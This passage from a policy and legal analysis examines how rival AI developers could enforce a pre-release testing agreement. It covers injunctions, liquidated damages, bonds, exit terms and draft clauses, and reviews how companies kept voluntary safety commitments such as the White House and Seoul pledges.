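A can now prove that the evaluator lost 21 days of access. The remedy determines what A gains from that proof, but A, B and C's document doesn't mention any.

If a contract doesn't specify a remedy, the usual one is damages, which is enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A buyer whose steel never arrives can buy steel elsewhere and claim the extra cost. Damages work poorly for an unsafe model release because most of the harm falls on people who aren't parties to the contract. If B breaks its agreement with A by releasing a model, and a criminal uses that model to shut down a hospital, A can't claim for the patients' injuries.

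A can claim for its lost sales, but courts require reasonable certainty about the amount. B could probably have launched on day 30 anyway, so A has to show which customers it lost because of the 21-day head start rather than a price cut or another company's launch. PharmAthene proved its lost profits in *SIGA*, but only after years of litigation over a single drug.

In rare cases, courts make a party hand over what it gained from a breach. Nebraska used more river water than an agreement allowed, and in *Kansas v Nebraska* (2015) the US Supreme Court ordered it to pay for Kansas's losses and give up $1.8 million of its gain. This remedy does little to deter B if B expects to get away with most breaches.

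### How fast each remedy works

The times in this table are rough estimates. The last column matters most, because B can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall weights it has published.

| Remedy | Time to take effect | If B hosts the model | If B has published the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or liquidated damages | Months to years | Compensates A and C | Compensates A and C |
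| Temporary court order | Hours to days | Takes the model offline | Too late |
| Emergency arbitration | Days to two weeks, longer if B refuses to comply | Takes the model offline | Too late |
| Bond or escrow | Days, if the evaluator's certificate is enough | B loses the money first and argues later | The same |
| Suspension of shared benefits | The same day | Puts pressure on B to comply | Deters the next breach only |
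| Expulsion | Weeks, if B gets a hearing | May free B from its duties | May free B from its duties |
| Publication of findings | Hours | Warns customers | Gives possible victims time to prepare |

A court order can prevent the harm from published weights only if it arrives before publication. A can't seek one if it first hears of the release from B's announcement, so the agreement should require B to tell the evaluator its planned release date several days ahead. Clause 7 already stops the evaluator from sharing that date with A and C.

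### Orders to stop a release

An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it. English courts usually refuse to order a party to perform a contract if damages would be adequate. In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court explained that the claimant needs a legitimate interest beyond money. Buyers of land have such an interest because every plot is unique. A has a good argument that it wanted testing, not compensation.

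It also helps that B promised *not* to do something. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the judge could not make a singer perform at Lumley's theatre but did forbid her to sing anywhere else. Similarly, a judge would find it easier to forbid a release than to supervise 30 days of cooperation with an evaluator.

American judges consider whether the claimant is likely to win, whether it faces harm that money cannot repair, how an order would affect each side, and where the public interest lies. The irreparable harm must be A's own, so the danger to hospitals counts only towards the public interest. A clause stating that early release causes irreparable harm can help. Delaware judges often accept such clauses, while federal judges tend to treat them as one piece of evidence.

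The claimant usually has to provide security in case the order proves wrong. If B earns $15 million a day from the model, it could ask A to put up $315 million for a 21-day delay. The parties can agree on a lower figure in advance, but a judge may not accept it.

Under the arbitration rules that A, B and C adopted in clause 4, an emergency arbitrator is appointed within one business day of a request and sets a timetable within two more. The arbitrator must find a risk of immediate, irreparable harm before issuing an order. If B ignores the order, A needs a court to enforce it. California law lets a party to an arbitration agreement go straight to court if the award might otherwise come too late to be useful.

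### How large a payment would deter B

Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties fix in advance as payable on breach. They save A from having to prove its loss, and a large enough sum could stop B from breaking its promise at all. B has no financial reason to release early if:

chance of detection × chance of an award × sum due ≥ gain from the breach

Suppose B gains $15 million a day by releasing 21 days early, for a total of $315 million. The release is public but the length of the evaluator's access is not, so A and C have a 0.6 chance of detecting the breach. If they detect it, they have a 0.7 chance of winning an award. For B's expected payment to match its gain, the sum due must be at least $315 million / (0.6 × 0.7) = $750 million.

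If B pays two years later, it can invest the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the sum rises to $750 million × 1.1² = $907.5 million.

A bond changes this calculation. B could place money in escrow with a neutral holder, or give A and C a letter of credit, under which a bank pays when it receives a specified document. Immediate payment removes the two-year discount. If the document is the evaluator's own certificate, payment also becomes more likely. The table adds these improvements one at a time, using invented probabilities.

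| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Chance of payment | B's gain if caught | Sum needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award paid after two years | 0.6 | 0.7 | $315m | $907.5m |
| Immediate payment from a bond | 0.6 | 0.7 | $315m | $750m |
| Bank pays on the evaluator's certificate | 0.6 | 0.95 | $315m | $553m |
| Daily access log as well | 0.95 | 0.95 | $315m | $349m |
| Order that takes the model down within three days as well | 0.95 | 0.95 | $45m | $79m |

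In the last row, B keeps three days' sales ($45 million) if the remedies work and the full $315 million if they fail. Its average gain is (0.9025 × 45) + (0.0975 × 315) = $71.3 million, and dividing by 0.9025 gives a necessary payment of $79 million. Better detection and a fast order reduce the necessary payment by more than 90 per cent. The last row doesn't apply if B publishes the weights.

The formula also assumes that B calmly compares gains and losses, which *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some reason to doubt. The paper analyses the choices of 338 people who played a development race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum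 that differed between groups. Players whose maximum was 90 per cent chose the unsafe option about as often as those whose maximum was 60 per cent. Company boards take more advice than players in an experiment, but raising an already heavy penalty may still achieve less than the formula implies.

### Why a court might strike the clause down

Courts in England and the United States refuse to enforce a fixed sum that they consider a penalty. Under section 356 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. California law, which A, B and C chose, is a little more generous to the claimant because, in a contract between businesses, B would have to show that the sum was unreasonable when they signed. But the California Supreme Court still looks for a reasonable relationship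 between the sum and the losses the parties could have expected.

The deterrence formula is based on B's gain, while these tests concern A and C's loss. Suppose A and C could reasonably expect to lose $4 million a day between them, or $84 million over 21 days. A clause requiring B to pay $907.5 million would set the amount at nearly 11 times that loss. Dividing by the chance of detection also makes B pay extra for breaches nobody discovers, which is hard to describe as compensation. If B challenged the clause, a spreadsheet showing the calculation would be strong evidence in its favor.

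Calling the payment "liquidated damages and not a penalty" would not make it enforceable. Adams Drafting's *As Liquidated Damages and Not As a Penalty* points out that, under the official comment to section 356, neither the parties' label nor their belief that the clause was valid matters.

English law leaves more room for deterrence. In *Cavendish*, the UK Supreme Court held that a clause is a penalty if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation. In a case decided with *Cavendish*, a driver overstayed a two-hour limit in a free car park by almost an hour. The company running the car park had lost nothing, but the court upheld its £85 charge because the company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available for shoppers.

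Two older decisions discussed in the judgment are closer to AI testing. In *Clydebank* (1904), shipbuilders had to pay Spain £500 for each week's delay in delivering warships. Warships earn no profit, so Spain's loss would have been hard to price. In *Dunlop* (1915), a tyre maker could charge a dealer £5 for every tyre sold below the list price, because undercutting threatened its whole distribution system. A and C could likewise argue that one early release threatens a whole system of testing. The dealer's promise in *Dunlop* would now be unlawful because it fixed resale prices, so A and C should rely on their interest in safety rather than their wish to stop B launching first.

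English courts also presume that well-advised companies of similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate. But no party has a legitimate interest in simply punishing a breach. If the clause fails, A must prove ordinary damages instead.

A larger sum can therefore defeat its own purpose. If raising it to $907.5 million halved the chance of a court awarding it, from 0.7 to 0.35, the sum needed would double to $1.815 billion, which would look even more like a penalty.

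Some drafters try to avoid the English rule by removing the promise. If the text lets B release early by paying $300 million, the payment is the price of a choice, not a remedy for breach. The rule doesn't apply to such a price, although judges look at the substance of the clause as well as its wording. This is a poor solution for a safety agreement, because B would have bought the right to release an untested model and A could not ask for an injunction.

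### What a bond can and cannot add

A bond secures payment, but it doesn't make a penalty valid. Section 356 makes a penal bond unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the actual loss. In England, a forfeited deposit can also be a penalty. The UK Supreme Court cites a case about a Jamaican land sale in which the seller could not keep a 25 per cent deposit because 10 per cent was customary.

In a New York case summarised by Casebriefs, the city of Rye let developers open six finished apartment buildings only after they posted a $100,000 bond to guarantee completion of six more. The developers owed $200 for each day of delay and finished more than 500 days late. In 1974 the state's highest court refused to award the city the full bond without a trial, because there was little sign that the delay had cost the city money. LexPlug's *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance* notes that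 a statute could have authorised a penal bond. Under a safety agreement, A and C would find it even harder to show a financial loss, because what they most want to protect has no market price.

Bonds also cost money even if nobody breaks a promise. If B puts $750 million in escrow at 4 per cent interest and could have earned 10 per cent elsewhere, the deposit costs it $45 million a year. A company the size of Google could afford that, but a small developer might not be able to join.

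### Benefits that B can lose

A and C can also offer B a benefit that it would lose by breaking the agreement. In *Cavendish*, Talal El Makdessi sold much of his stake in an advertising group and agreed not to compete with it. When he broke that promise, he lost the right to later instalments of up to about $44 million. The UK Supreme Court upheld the clause because he was to earn those instalments partly by staying loyal, and it treated the reduction as a price adjustment. A, B and C could similarly pay into a fund for shared computing power and give each company its share only after it completes the required tests. Judges would check whether withholding a share was a disguised punishment, so the share should reflect what a compliant member contributes.

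In the same judgment, the court discusses a shipowners' mutual insurance club that retrospectively withdrew cover from members who failed to pay. It thought one appeal judge might well have been right to find this perfectly reasonable. AI developers could similarly suspend B's access to shared test equipment. But they should keep sending B warnings about jailbreaks and stolen weights, since withholding those would make B's models more dangerous.

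Suspending B is usually better than expelling it. Expulsion ends B's benefits but may also end its duties, which is what a company that regrets signing wants. A and C should suspend B's vote and benefits while keeping its testing duties in force.

Publishing a breach is fast and needs no judge. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which customers may discover that a developer has been unsafe and stop using its product, leaving the developer with no earnings from it in that round. If safe development earns 4 in a round and cheating on a safe rival earns 6, a one-in-three chance of discovery would remove the advantage of cheating. Real customers may be less strict, particularly if the unsafe model is the best on the market.

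### Why rivals might comply without a court

Companies that expect to deal with one another for years may keep promises that nobody could enforce. B gains once by cheating but loses the benefits of cooperation afterwards. If cooperation is worth *v* to B in each release cycle, its future value is:

δ*v* / (1 − δ)

Here δ is the weight B gives to the next cycle. It falls if B is impatient or doubts that there will be a next cycle. With *v* at $60 million and δ at 0.9, future cooperation is worth $540 million, so B would not give it up for $315 million. With δ at 0.8, it is worth only $240 million, so B would cheat. A developer that expects its next model to decide the race has a very low δ.

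Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a different reason for restraint, which is that a disaster could ruin both firms. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

Their equations compare racing with keeping to the safe pace for two firms that are level with each other and with safety research. Let *k* be the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. Keeping to the safe pace is worth at least as much to each firm as racing if the effective risk of disaster per year is at least (1 − *g*)*k*. If profits grow by 20 per cent a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, this threshold is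 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year.

In this model, permanent restraint is unstable if the risk is low. If the risk is high, only restraint is stable. In between, both restraint and racing are stable, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An unenforceable agreement could help here by changing those expectations, which is the best argument for a document like the Accord. But the model's firms care only about their own profits, so a danger that is large for the public but small for the companies would not slow them down.

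Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer gap between building a capability and deploying it lets a firm gain a bigger lead before its rival can react. Competition law is a good reason to stop the evaluator telling A, B and C about each other's plans, but without that information they find it harder to trust one another.

Retaliation may also be too weak to deter cheating. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) uses a model in which two developers, A and B, share a market in proportion to their speed. If the market is worth 10 per round, safety costs 1 and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, each developer earns 4 when both are safe. If B alone cheats, it earns 6. If A retaliates by cheating too, B earns 5, which is still more than it earned by cooperating. Only the risk of an accident, which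 these figures leave out, could make B regret cheating. The paper concludes that a race of this kind needs measures beyond reciprocity.

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and players who fell behind also tended to choose it. These findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their planned comparisons showed no effect, but they suggest that one breach can lead to others. Retaliation by racing also endangers the public, which did nothing wrong. A and C would do better to withdraw B's benefits and keep testing their own models.

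### Leaving, changing the rules and letting everyone go

A, B and C may be able to leave even though their document has no exit clause, because courts often let a party leave a contract with no end date after giving reasonable notice. B's breach could also free A and C, because a serious breach by one party can excuse the others from performing. The agreement should say that one company's failure to test doesn't release the others.

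Developers are more willing to make a promise if they can later withdraw, since no board wants to accept unknown rules permanently. But a short notice period makes the promise nearly ineffective. If B can resign on 30 days' notice and training a model takes four months, B can give notice when training starts and be free long before launch. Clause 5 prevents this by keeping B bound for any model it began training before its resignation took effect. With 180 days' notice and four months of training, B's first unrestricted release would come about ten months after it gave notice. The clause also needs to cover new models built from old weights, or B could relabel an existing model as new.

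North Korea's exit from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why drafters should also settle how notice periods run. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before the three months ended. In 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed only one day of notice remained.

Majority voting lets the companies update the rules as research advances, and a company may sign more readily if one rival can't block every improvement. But under clause 1, any two of the three companies could weaken the Council's Rules. A two-thirds vote could be enough to make the rules stricter, but weakening them should require everyone's consent, including the evaluator's. No amendment should apply to a model already in training, because the companies could then shorten the tests whenever a launch was urgent.

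Companies also fear waiting while an outsider takes the market. A clause that releases everyone if a non-member pulls ahead addresses that fear, but it can also destroy the agreement. Developer D released an untested model the day after A, B and C signed, so such a clause could have freed all three that same day. SAFA would face the same problem because, according to 李, many developers of open models were expected to stay outside its first assessments.

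The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in London in 1936 had a narrower exit term. It capped battleships at 35,000 tons but let the parties exceed that cap if a country outside the treaty did. When Japan, which had not signed, would not say what it was building, the parties agreed in 1938 to raise the cap to 45,000 tons. A limit therefore stayed in place until war ended the arrangement a year later.

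OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework similarly allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to first confirm that the risk had changed and to publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in 2026, also with competitors in mind. In an agreement among rivals, the evaluator should decide whether a developer outside the agreement has pulled ahead, because a company that wants to launch will readily believe that one has.

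A, B and C could add:

> 13. A Party shall tell the Evaluator, in confidence, the planned release date of a covered model at least five working days before releasing it. The Evaluator may ask an arbitrator or a court to stop a release that would breach clause 11.
>
> 14. A Party that releases a covered model early shall pay the other Parties $4 million for each missing day of access. The Parties estimate that the others would lose this amount in sales. A bank's letter of credit for $120 million shall secure this payment. The bank shall pay when the Evaluator certifies the number of missing days.
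>
> 15. One Party's breach does not release any other Party from its testing duties.
>
> 16. A Party may resign on 180 days' written notice, which it cannot suspend. Clause 5 also covers any model built from the weights of a covered model. The letter of credit shall stay in place until the last duty under clause 5 ends.
>
> 17. Despite clause 1, a change that weakens a testing duty requires the consent of every Party and the Evaluator. Such a change does not apply to a model already in training.
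>
> 18. If the Evaluator certifies that a non-member has released a model without independent testing, the testing period falls to 15 days for models no more capable than that one. No Party may release a model in which the Evaluator has found a listed danger.

Under clause 14, B would owe $84 million for its 21 missing days. That is slightly more than the $79 million needed to deter B if the log, the letter of credit and a quick order all work as planned. The sum also has a fair chance of surviving a challenge that it is a penalty, because it grows with each missing day and follows A and C's expected losses.

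## Checking how voluntary promises have been kept

A, B and C could avoid paying for letters of credit and emergency arbitrators if developers generally kept promises that nobody can enforce. Researchers and campaigners have checked several of the promises AI developers have made since 2023, and industries such as chemicals and nuclear power have a longer record of voluntary promises.

### Scoring the White House commitments

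The most detailed check is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to look for dangers (external red-teaming). Two researchers independently answered every question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

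The companies scored 53 per cent on average, ranging from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Half of them had published evidence of external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only those two had agreements that let a government body examine their models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, whichever of the paper's two averages is used. The abstract gives 17 per cent and the results section gives 22.9 per cent. The text lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, but the chart gives it full marks, which seems to explain the difference.

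A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. Just one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company could guard its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. It might have a good reason for silence, because describing its defences could help a thief.

Scores could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. Every company passed the question on reporting what its models can do, which a seller would normally do anyway.

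The researchers had to write their own criteria for compliance because the commitments contained none. Two people who applied these criteria to the same companies still disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. A claimant trying to prove a breach in court would have the same difficulty, and the company's lawyers would argue for a more lenient reading of each commitment.

### Tracking the Seoul commitments

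The central promise made at Seoul was that companies would publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. This promise is easier to check because a company keeps it by publishing a document. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025 version) lists frameworks from at least ten of the original 16 signatories.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported in February that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. This is consistent with METR's list, which includes Meta and xAI, because METR listed published documents, while the Midas Project judged whether companies had done everything they had promised.

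The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, including the companies' survey answers. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

These grades don't measure whether companies kept specific promises, because the experts used their own views of good safety practice and chose their own weights. But the report also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable replacement.

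### Google's missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models on standard tests by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that critics saw this as a breach of the promises Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit.

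The main events, mostly from TIME, were:

- **3 April:** Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no safety report because the release was "experimental", and that Google had already run safety tests. By then, Google had opened the model to all its free users.
- **16 April:** Google published a short model card with a brief section on safety.
- **28 April:** Google expanded the card to 17 pages, with results from specific tests. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.
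- **29 August:** Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI.

The letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers and government agencies involved.

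Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had undergone rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other testers, three of which it named. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. The Seoul commitments call for public reporting but set no deadline, so a report published 34 days after the model's release was not clearly late. PauseAI concedes this in its analysis, saying that the delay violated the "spirit" of the first commitment. It alleges an explicit violation only of the eighth, under which companies explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. This charge is stronger because Google had not answered when reporters asked whether any government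 had tested the model.

The institute's late access matters more for safety than the late paperwork, because a tester who first sees a model after its release cannot delay the release. The late access was probably not a breach, though, since the Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the timing to them. B would not have that choice, because it promised 30 days' access before release. If the agreement applied as soon as anyone outside the company could use the model, B also could not avoid its promise by calling the release "experimental".

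Public pressure did achieve something, because Google eventually said who had tested the model. That took five months, during which anyone could use it.

Other developers have published late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published a safety report 22 days later. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". When the parliamentarians wrote their letter, xAI had not published a report for Grok 4, released in July.

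### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each would require. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready in time. A rewritten policy without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026.

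Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, trace an exception that began as a footnote about extreme emergencies. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to let itself lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for not correcting the impression that its promise was firm.

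| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Implied promise to pause, with an exception for less careful competitors | No general promise to pause |
| Delay in view of competitors | Competitors could be a reason to relax safeguards | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors are all demonstrably safer |
| Protecting weights against attacks by states | A future duty for Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
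| Safeguards already in force | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published the same day. The company said it had struggled to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a longer laboratory trial had not settled whether they were dangerous. It also said governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, Anthropic doubted that any company could implement the strictest safeguards alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

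Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The AI Safety Index still recommends that Anthropic restore the promise. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that if reaching a threshold triggers a pause, a company has a reason to deny having reached it. They worry that other developers will copy Anthropic's retreat without also adopting its new risk reports.

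Anthropic did not obviously break the old policy. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it said that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. A study that checks whether companies follow their current rules would therefore find nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the new version after five weeks. Under clause 17 of A, B and C's agreement, by contrast, B could weaken a testing duty only if A, C and the evaluator all agreed.

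Anthropic's argument about competitors is also a good argument for a contract. If pausing alone would put it at too great a disadvantage, it needs its rivals to promise to pause too. Its new policy only partly meets that need, because Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead and whether its rivals are safe, and the rivals have promised it nothing in return.

The earlier policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. The company says it developed better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content in order to comply, and it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. This is its own account, but the safeguards are real, and it describes their cost as reasonable. Anthropic later withdrew the promise when it expected that keeping it would also mean falling behind.

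### Evidence from chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies in the main trade association had to pledge to follow codes on pollution and safety. In the early years, the programme did not require anyone outside the industry to certify compliance, and the association did not expel companies that broke the codes.

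Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used public records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 factories between 1987 and 1996 and compared factories of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

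The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later reported mixed results. In a 2013 paper, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In another paper that year, they estimated that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the owner's plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

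If the same is true of AI, we would expect developers to be more reliable about guarding their weights, which competitors would like to steal, than about delaying a profitable release. The low White House scores for model-weight security seem to be evidence against this, but they may only reflect secrecy about security measures.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

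The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut a reactor, backs up INPO. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how much this mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped remove them, but only after the shutdown had stopped the plant from earning money.

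INPO's members also had less reason to distrust one another than AI developers do. Most sold electricity in separate regions, so a plant manager could show a visiting inspector everything without helping a competitor. The members knew that another serious accident anywhere could close all their reactors. SAFA's founders compete for the same customers, and under the reported plan no regulator or insurer would back up SAFA's findings.

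In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to find and report their own violations. Factories were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it.

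This suggests that A and C should examine B's record before relying on its signature. It also suggests that frequent inspection supports voluntary promises, which is a reason to give the evaluator daily logs even if nobody expects to go to court.

### Who chooses to sign

Comparing signatories with other companies can mislead, because companies choose whether to sign. King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. Simply comparing pollution levels would therefore have made the programme look worse than it was, so they compared rates of improvement.

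Compliance scores for AI commitments probably overstate the effect of signing. In Wang and colleagues' study, the seven companies that first signed the White House commitments scored an average of 69 per cent, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They scored each company only once and had no non-signatories for comparison, so they could not tell whether signing had changed companies' behaviour.

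In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published scores for AI companies on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. These scores allow a rough comparison between companies that signed and companies that did not.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes, as Google | 2.01 |
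| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | Yes, as Zhipu | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | No | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | Yes | 0.33 |

The four companies that signed both undertakings average 2.07. The three that signed only at Seoul average 0.62, slightly below the 0.67 average of the two that signed neither. These figures are little evidence that signing at Seoul made companies safer.

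However, nine companies are too few to prove anything. The top four are also large American developers that could afford big safety teams before they signed. The experts gave credit for publishing safety frameworks, which the Seoul signatories had promised to do, so part of the score may measure whether companies kept that promise.

Sanctions can affect who joins as well as how members behave. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in 2003. Programmes without a credible threat of expulsion tended to attract companies that polluted more than their peers, while a forestry programme that had expelled members attracted cleaner ones. The $120 million letter of credit in clause 14 could work similarly. A developer that planned to cheat would hesitate to provide one, so A and C would learn much more about B's intentions from its willingness to do so than from its signature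 on a pledge with no money at stake.

### What these records say about contracts

The AI studies provide fairly firm evidence that companies keep unenforceable pledges unevenly, that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its pledge, and that a company can revise its own pledge when keeping it becomes burdensome. These findings don't show that half of all contractual promises about AI testing would fail too.

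Enforceable agreements on AI oversight are rarer than pledges and mostly private, so nobody has a comparable sample of them. Even with the well-documented Bangladesh Accord, it is hard to tell how much the threat of arbitration contributed. Counting lawsuits would not help much, because if B gives the evaluator 30 days for fear of losing $4 million for each missing day, there is no dispute to count.

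Besides being enforceable, contracts usually have more precise terms than pledges, although a contract to "protect children" would be nearly as hard to check as the pledge to do so was. The companies willing to sign contracts may also be more careful to begin with. If developers kept their contracts better than their pledges, a researcher would therefore still have to work out whether the threat of a lawsuit was the reason.

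A better test would compare promises made by the same developer. OpenAI, for example, has publicly pledged to work with outside assessors and has signed an agreement giving Apollo Research four months of access. If OpenAI kept its specific agreements but not its vaguer pledges, differences between companies could not explain this, though the agreements' greater precision still might.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they are doing anything they would not have done anyway. A, B and C could go further and record where they started:

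> 19. Within 30 days of signing, each Party shall tell the Evaluator how many days outside testers had access to each of its last three models before release. Every six months, the Evaluator shall publish these figures and those for every covered model released since.

If access rose from 10 days to 30 after the three companies signed, the agreement would be a likely cause. But if D and other non-members lengthened their tests by as much in the same period, something else would probably explain the change.

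## Using consumer and securities law against a broken promise

B could be liable for what it told the public even if a court decided that its agreement with A and C was not a contract. Suppose B's sales page said, "An independent evaluator has 30 days' access to every frontier model before we release it", and B left that sentence up when it released its model on the ninth day. Buyers, rivals, investors and public authorities may have claims if the sentence misled people.

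### The three elements of deception

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC has used the same three-part test for deception since 1983 and applied it to AI in a draft policy statement in July 2026. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that the test requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material to the consumer's decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

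B's sentence is plainly a representation, but it is also a promise, and promises are harder to call false. If B sincerely promised 30 days in January and changed its mind in June, it did not lie in January. But the sentence was still on the sales page in June, when it was no longer true and buyers would take it as a description of the model on sale. If B had deleted the sentence and announced the nine days before taking any orders, new customers would have had no grounds for complaint.

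Customers who had already paid for a year might still object, and the FTC could call the broken promise unfair instead of deceptive. The pest-control company Orkin raised the annual fee for its termite guarantee after promising more than 200,000 customers that it would not. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this was unfair. But unfairness requires substantial injury to consumers, and B's customers would struggle to quantify the harm from a shorter test, whereas Orkin's could show that their bills had gone up.

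B's sentence is also likely to mislead, since "30 days" has one natural meaning. But a judge would probably treat "We take safety seriously" as puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on.

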